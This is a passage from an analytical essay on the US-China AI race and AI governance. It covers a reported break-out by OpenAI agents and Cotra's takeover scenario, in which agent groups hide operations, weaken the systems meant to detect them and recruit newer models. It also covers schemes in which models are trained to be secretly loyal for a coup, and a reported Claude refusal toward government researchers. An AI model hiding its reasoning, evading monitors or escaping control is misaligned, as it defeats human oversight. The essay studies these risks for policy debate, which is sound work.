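OpenAI could stop its agents because it could read their reasoning and switch off the computers they ran on. A superintelligence might hide its reasoning, foresee the shutdown or persuade someone to prevent it. OpenAI's success in 2026 is therefore only slight evidence that a far more capable system could be contained.

The attack is also an imperfect guide to how likely the winner is to lose control. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, weakened their safeguards and given many of them tasks that nobody had solved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. According to Fortune (2026), an engineer at Hugging Face thought that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Better isolation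 and an honest way to give up on impossible tasks might have prevented much of what happened.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such incidents should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence would escape control. They put the probability of a break-out like July's at 90% if control is going to fail and 70% if it is going to hold, since careless companies have accidents in both cases. The attack should raise their estimate only to about 36%. Learning that the company contained the break-out should then lower it by about a point, because almost everyone expected systems of this kind to be containable.

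The public record is also incomplete, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. That companies contained every known break-out is therefore weak evidence of how many they missed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the evidence shows much more. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gave her personal view that, compared with the cheating she knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that a group of agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as they appear, while the company hands over more and more of its work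 to these models. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, and she worries that later groups will hide better, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

Cotra extrapolates from how the agents behaved to what future ones might attempt. The agents cooperated at great length, and some accepted failure on their own tasks to gain information for the others, which surprised her. But one reader doubted that most ways of seizing power would be available within six months, and another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks. The first step in Cotra's sequence does not require anyone to seize power by then, so the first reader's objection applies only to the later steps.

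Amodei made a similar forecast in September 2026, when he called for slowing down. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both forecasts are about agents' capabilities, which companies can test in sealed environments before any disaster. If careful tests in 2027 find that agents still cannot do these things, the case for an early loss of control will be weaker.

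The evidence so far supports the first half of Tegmark's claim much better than the second. Developers cannot yet reliably keep their best models within their instructions, and monitoring them is getting harder. Whether this will still be true when someone builds a superintelligence depends on research that nobody has done yet and how much time there is to do it. The 2026 incidents do not establish a probability above 90%, which is a judgement about that future. They do make very small probabilities harder to defend, because the superforecasters gave theirs in 2022, before any AI system had behaved like this.

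### Has anyone met Tegmark's challenge?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark demanded both a published plan and quantitative safety guarantees. A plan could be published without coming close to providing such guarantees.

AI companies have now published actual safety plans. Google DeepMind released a technical paper on its approach to AGI safety in April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes combining isolated environments, monitoring and alignment training so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This is a reasonable plan for today's models, but not yet for a superintelligence, which might defeat both the isolation and the monitoring at once.

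A safety case, the kind of documented argument one of Tegmark's readers had in mind, is the nearest thing to his guarantees. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer must state what could go wrong, explain why it will not, and give evidence for each step, so a critic can attack a particular step instead of a general assurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI in the same month Tegmark published his essay.

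Two years later OpenAI began to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors is difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November the company said it had introduced the documents.

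No developer appears to have published an upper limit on the probability that its future AGI will escape control, so Tegmark's second demand has not been met. The reason OpenAI gives also suggests that progress will be slow. Reactor designers can combine the measured failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the risk for a whole plant, and Tegmark notes that the limit on the probability of a meltdown is below one in a million a year. An AI developer would need to show that evidence from one model still applies to the next, but GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace.

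## Would China race if the democracies held back?

Whether the coalition should hold back depends heavily on r, the chance in the illustrative model that China races anyway. Aschenbrenner thinks this chance is high. He accepted in 2024 that American companies had bet far more on AI than Chinese ones, but he compared dismissing China to dismissing Google when ChatGPT appeared. He expects the Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort to catch up once it understands what AGI means.

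Tegmark expects the Party to stop its own companies out of self-interest, without any treaty. In the comments on *The Hopium Wars*, a reader, Akash, asked what Tegmark would advise if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible. Akash could see only two options, which were to race to get there first (essentially the entente strategy) or to hold back and hope that Beijing changes its mind. Tegmark repeated that both governments would act out of self-interest and did not say which option he would choose.

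The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they assume Chinese leaders hold different beliefs. Aschenbrenner describes what those leaders would do if they came to believe that AGI would decide the balance of power, and Tegmark describes what they would do if they came to believe that nobody could control it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows how China behaves before its leaders are committed to either belief. During those years, American companies were racing and Washington was restricting chips, so nobody has seen how China behaves when the United States holds back.

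### What is China trying to build?

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. It targets more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and a country could meet them with models a year behind the best. Tegmark would not object to most of the plan, since it consists largely of what he calls tool AI. Anthropic, which believes Beijing is determined to lead in AI, also reads AI Plus as a push for adoption.

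In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention both to developing AGI and to guarding against the risks. A 2017 national plan had already set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but neither the plan nor the Politburo's call amounts to a crash programme.

Chinese companies are more direct. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that it was short of advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. That September he called AGI only a first step toward a superintelligence that could improve itself.

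China is spending heavily on AI. In 2024 the state put 344 billion yuan into the third round of its main chip fund, and in January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Despite this spending, Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories lack the compute, revenue and capital to compete at the frontier. The spending shows that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, but it would look much the same whether or not the leadership wanted AGI.

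Several specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, and one of Tegmark's readers pointed to research suggesting that China is not especially interested in AGI. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

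The absence of a Chinese AGI project from public documents is weak evidence that none exists, because a government would not announce a secret project. More importantly, even if Beijing has no such project, China could still race through Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors, just as American companies are plainly racing without a government project to build AGI. Some of what people call the Chinese race would also continue whatever Washington did.

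| What China is pursuing | Evidence | Would it continue if the democracies held back from AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout the economy | AI Plus targets | Almost certainly |
| Military AI | The army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms, according to Anthropic | Probably, since the American forces are doing the same |
| Its own advanced chips | State funds dating from 2014 | Yes, perhaps with less urgency |
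| AGI | Companies' stated goals and the Politburo's call for attention | Unknown, and this is the r that matters |

### Would the Party stop its own companies?

The Chinese Communist Party has the power to restrain the country's AI companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's initial public offering days before it would have become the largest in history, and they spent the next two years disciplining the technology industry. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to sway opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

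But these rules mostly govern the content AI gives people. A supporting technical standard calls for developers to test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of which concern political content, discrimination or privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore build a very capable model and use it internally to design the next one without approval. Amodei's June 2026 proposal for regulating deployment has a similar weakness.

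Chinese officials do discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In 2024 a standards committee under the country's internet regulator published a safety framework that mentions the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In November 2026 he told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

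Chinese state media have carried Tegmark's argument as made by another scientist, Geoffrey Hinton. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's national broadcaster, quoted Hinton as saying that Washington and Moscow worked together in the 1950s to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

These statements also serve China's interests, because China is behind and a government that is behind has reasons to recommend openness and restraint even if it is not afraid of AI. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and praised open-source models, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. A commentary on a state-run news site, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed talks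 with Washington on AI risks but also condemned technological and trade barriers, which would include American chip controls. Better evidence that Beijing fears AI would be a decision that gave up a lead or a profit, such as a regulator blocking a powerful model because its developer could not show that it was controllable. No such case appears to be public.

Prominent Chinese scientists have less reason to feign concern about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan later supported the call for a ban on superintelligence. Their seniority suggests that the Party tolerates their views and perhaps listens to them. But Hinton and Bengio have been just as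 prominent in the West, and their warnings haven't stopped American companies from racing.

The record of Chinese laboratories supports Tegmark least. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading ones published any results from safety evaluations, and none published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic and CAISI both have a stake, as noted earlier, and the tests measure whether a model will help a criminal, not whether it would escape control. These findings suggest a general lack of care, though laboratories may run tests they do not publish. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary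 safety commitments in December 2024.

Tegmark's forecast depends on the Party recognising that a system is uncontrollable before a company finishes building it. The Party has the power to intervene and a strong motive, since it has tolerated no rival centre of authority since 1949. But the public record does not show that its leaders think AGI is both near and uncontrollable, and the same fear of rivals could persuade them that they must have the most powerful AI themselves. The evidence therefore supports a value of r well below 1, but not near zero.

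### How seeking superiority could start the race

The value of r may depend on what the coalition says and does, because of what political scientists call a security dilemma. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn, and each side takes the other's response as proof of bad intentions. This can happen even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

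AI comes close to that worst case because the same model can be used for attack and defence. Anthropic's partners have used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic, in turn, warned that if a Chinese laboratory had reached this level first, the Party could have used the model to break into critical American infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described American progress as defensive, saying that the country's laboratories must keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed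 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The entente strategy makes this misunderstanding more likely because it declares an intention to gain military superiority. Amodei may have wanted that superiority only as a deterrent, but a Chinese planner has to prepare for the possibility that it would be used for more. Amodei meant the phrase "eternal 1991" hopefully, but the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year, and Xi has held up its fall as a warning to his own officials. A Chinese leader could reasonably read the strategy as a plan to bring down his party too.

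The model shows how this could become self-fulfilling. With its starting values, racing is worth −35.6 to the coalition and holding back is worth −65r. If r is 40%, holding back scores −26 and is the better choice. If announcing a bid for superiority raises r to 70%, holding back scores −45.5 and racing looks better. An official who examined the numbers only after the announcement would conclude that the strategy had been justified all along.

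A security dilemma exists only if both countries mainly want to be safe. Amodei's case against China leading in AI rests largely on the Party's autocracy, but autocracy is about how a government treats its own people, and the threat to foreigners depends on how aggressive it is abroad. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression by the Party. One of Tegmark's readers suggested that China has gone to war less readily than the United States, then asked whether that reflected a more peaceful culture or only less power. Nobody can answer that from the record, because China has never had as much power as the United States has. China also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so its neighbours have reason to worry whatever its form of government.

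Beijing's official reactions to export controls partly fit the security dilemma. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The next month China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Both governments then shelved these measures under a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China likewise threatened countermeasures against the November 2026 rule on chip rentals. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably cross "a pretty big red line". China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

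Withholding metals is retaliation in a trade dispute and does not bring AGI any closer. Chips are more closely tied to the race. Bessent attributed the shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chip industry. But Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial plan years before the United States first restricted AI chips in 2022. American policy made an existing ambition more urgent. If the coalition dropped the language of supremacy and loosened its controls, China would probably hurry less but still compete.

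### Would rivals let the coalition win?

China could also stay behind and sabotage the leader. That threat is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, introduced earlier. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, developed the strategy with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival. If the bid succeeded, the rival could dictate terms to everyone. If the rival lost control of its system, everyone might die. The threatened country therefore has good reason to act before either happens. It could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally fire missiles at its data centres, which are hard to hide and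 easy to damage. The paper argues that the major powers already deter one another in this way.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a crash American programme to build superintelligence because the programme's supporters assume that rivals would not intervene while the United States gained permanent superiority or risked everyone's lives. To keep deterrence from escalating into war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a bid for AI dominance, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI work to be reassured. They also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and they want the United States to keep competing, partly by making more of its own chips.

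The argument strengthens the earlier objection to Aschenbrenner's timetable. It also partly supports Tegmark, since the rival acts out of self-interest to prevent an uncontrolled AGI. But Tegmark expects each government to restrain its own companies, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on each government's threats to restrain the other.

Sabotage may be a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A country has to know that its rival is close, and a breakthrough in training methods might be invisible to satellites. Damage to one data centre might delay the leader by only weeks if copies of the model survived elsewhere. The victim of a cyberattack would have to decide whether it was a limited warning or the start of a war. A government that bombed a data centre on American soil would risk nuclear retaliation. No major power has publicly threatened such an attack, so nobody knows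 how far a rival would go. The threat might still make a government cautious, but it could also persuade one to hide its work, which would make the danger harder for everyone to judge.

AI adds another way for such a crisis to start. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the intrusion would look much like the first stage of sabotage, and Chinese officials would have little time to find out whether it was deliberate.

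### The dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun to prepare for that kind of accident. According to CCTV News, they first agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold government talks on AI again.

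In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither promised to slow down or limit anything.

The channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably cover cases where an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and then an agreed threshold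 for warning the other side.

Those rules matter because governments can't report what companies have not told them. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), OpenAI did not notice its agent's June break-in at the Australian health site until August, and did not tell Australia until 10 September. If the site had belonged to the Chinese armed forces, a delay of nearly three months would have made a crisis channel useless.

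It is unclear how far the channel has got. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, said in the same programme that he understood it was already running. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By then Bessent, who leads the American side, had set out broader aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists preventing misunderstandings and keeping human judgement in control, along with the shared testing methods and warnings mentioned earlier.

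Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two countries would also have to define a "major" action. A commander who approved a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy the wording without exercising much judgement.

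The understanding between Trump and Xi covers weapons, not the AI race. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, in which "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference that day. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he had told the other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

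Both governments had promised another exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither side appears to have published an account of a separate working session. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of safety talks had probably fallen since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The affair exposed a quarrel inside Trump's cabinet, and Chinese officials no longer know "who they can talk to". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, soon after a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation from both sides after that.

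## Would the coalition's victory be a victory for democracy?

In the illustrative model, the coalition scores 10 if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI. That score assumes that a victory for the coalition's governments would also be good for the people they govern. If researchers solved the control problem, a superintelligence would do what its owners told it to. People would no longer have to fear the superintelligence itself, but they would depend on whoever gave it orders.

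### Why it might matter who wins

Elected governments make terrible mistakes, but voters can remove them, judges can overrule them and journalists can expose them. Dictatorships have fewer such checks, and Aschenbrenner feared that AI would remove one of the most important, which is that soldiers and police can refuse to obey.

Amodei makes the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and adds that a balance of power between countries would not protect people from their own rulers. Several blocs with equally good AI might be unable to conquer one another, yet each could repress its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens could not fight back because they would have no powerful AI of their own. He therefore wants to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens no other country.

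Recent events give this argument some support. Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share sale less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The American government also tried to punish a critic, Anthropic, but the company could take it to an independent court. Anthropic sued the US military in March 2026 and won one of its two cases. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November with the other case still open, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

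### How the winners could lose their democracy

A president who wanted to stay in power after losing an election would need thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate. American law adds safeguards such as the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home. Amodei worries that a government could get around these safeguards because AI tools take so few people to run. He mainly fears too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a handful commanding an army of drones.

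*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the loyalty might go unnoticed as the model spread through the government and armed forces. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. All of these schemes work better if the AI obeys perfectly, so solving the control problem would make this danger worse.

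Power could also shift without a coup. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for ordinary people's work, and if AI did most of that work, governments would have less reason to listen to the public. He points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of American output in his day. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived.

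The lead the strategy seeks would make these dangers harder to correct. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and that a leader may be able to use its models to extend its lead. He uses both points to explain why China must not get ahead, but they apply equally to an American president or a company that took control of the leading system. If the strategy succeeded, no outside rival would be strong enough to resist them. Guarding the laboratories against spies, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice what happened inside.

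Even a modest risk of this kind weakens the case for racing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coalition's victory leads to a dictatorship at home, and that its citizens consider this as bad as a rival's victory, a loss of 50. The expected value of winning and keeping control falls from 10 to −2. With the model's other starting values, the coalition should then race only if it thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to race anyway, up from 55%.

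### What Amodei would forbid

Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this rule to four uses of AI.

| Use of AI | What he fears | His rule for democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of their own people | A government could read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with it | Never |
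| Mass propaganda aimed at their own people | A system that knew someone for years could reshape that person's opinions | Never |
| Fully autonomous weapons | A few people could command an army without anyone else's cooperation | Great caution, with safeguards in place first |
| Strategic decision-making | A "virtual Bismarck" could plan a seizure of power | Close scrutiny, with safeguards |

He does not think existing law is enough to enforce the first rule. He argues that recording every conversation on public streets would probably be constitutional. Nobody used to have the staff to listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee the most powerful systems.

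He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. These companies train the best models and can influence many millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He proposes that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products for propaganda.

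His list of limits is more specific than anything Aschenbrenner or Altman offered in 2024, but the worst abuses would come from the people responsible for enforcing it. He compares democracies to an immune system that might attack the body it protects, yet he still wants to make them as strong as possible. His plan depends on legislators setting the limits before anyone has enough power to ignore them.

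### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A month after Amodei published these limits, the US government punished his company for insisting on two limits of its own. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those terms applied. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

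On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He rejected domestic mass surveillance on principle, and noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might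 one day prove critical to defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon the same day. Within a week Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems, and State Department staff had instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

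Hegseth argued publicly that elected leaders, "not unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. The argument is serious, because a company that could veto military operations would also hold power without accountability. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions covered broad areas of use. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their agreement.

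In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Lin found that the government's conduct did not match its stated fears. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

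In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result by two votes to one when it reviewed a separate Pentagon order issued under another law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke publicly about AI safety. At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

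Anthropic has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute supports the entente strategy in one respect. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's broadest penalty within about a month, and Anthropic kept criticising the administration while it sued. But her final ruling took six months, and the Washington case is still open. If Aschenbrenner is right that an intelligence explosion could take AI from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, a president could gain overwhelming power while the courts were still deciding whether the first step was legal.

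The dispute also shows how little a company's red lines can do. Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut the model down. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If every frontier company had refused together, the Pentagon would have had a harder choice, but a few executives would have been deciding defence policy. Only legislation could give the limits Amodei wants democratic authority. A draft of next year's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, but it would not forbid the government to use AI for mass surveillance.

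The appeals court's reasoning also bears on how to prevent a coup. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The majority cited, among other evidence, an earlier incident in which Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions. The district court had found that those researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

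An army needs equipment that works when soldiers rely on it, but if AI replaces many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, a model's ability to refuse becomes one of the few remaining obstacles to a coup. Legislators could require military AI to reject a short list of plainly illegal orders and let independent testers check that it does. Without such a rule, the military has a strong incentive to buy the most obedient model.

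### Who belongs to the coalition?

Amodei never listed the coalition's members, and American policy has not sorted countries by how democratic they are. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies and partners buy advanced AI chips freely. It capped purchases by many other countries, including the democracies Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Its supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in January 2026. The administration's November rule on chip rentals requires licences for many shipments to Brazil, a democracy, and Singapore, a founding member of the pact. Keeping chips from Chinese companies is a sensible aim for a coalition against China, but it has little to do with promoting democracy.

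Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies that ban political parties. They also have the cheap energy and enormous investment funds that AI companies need. OpenAI is working with the Emirati company G42 on a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both G42 and MGX, a fund that has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025.

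Two months before that round, *Wired* obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf. He admitted that this could enrich dictators, but wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. Taking investment is less dangerous than building a large data centre that a government could seize, because an investor does not run the models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that such data centres might help democracies compete with China but advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak. The message still shows how the race weakens the coalition's principles, because a company that believes it must stay ahead will find it hard to turn down an autocrat's money.

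Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan, Brazil and France, are rich or populous enough to matter but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud computing companies). If the coalition won, Canadians would depend on decisions made in Washington and California and, unlike Americans, could not vote out a president who abused that power.

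Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition would create the same dependence. According to his February statement, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Few people in the coalition would object to that decision, but an American company or president could cut off a friendly country just as easily. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on an American model would have to consider that risk whenever it disagreed with Washington. A U.S. election could also change the terms of the bargain after a country had come to rely on it.

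Middle powers have more bargaining power now than they would after an American victory. The United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign electricity, all of which a superintelligence might eventually help it replace. Middle powers could therefore ask early for a formal say in how the coalition uses its most powerful systems, or for data centres on their own soil that Washington could not switch off. This would make the coalition more democratic and leave its other members better able to resist an American president who tried to seize power. But keeping copies of the best models in more countries would give spies more places to steal them from, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the largest clusters in the United States.

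### Whose interests does the race story serve?

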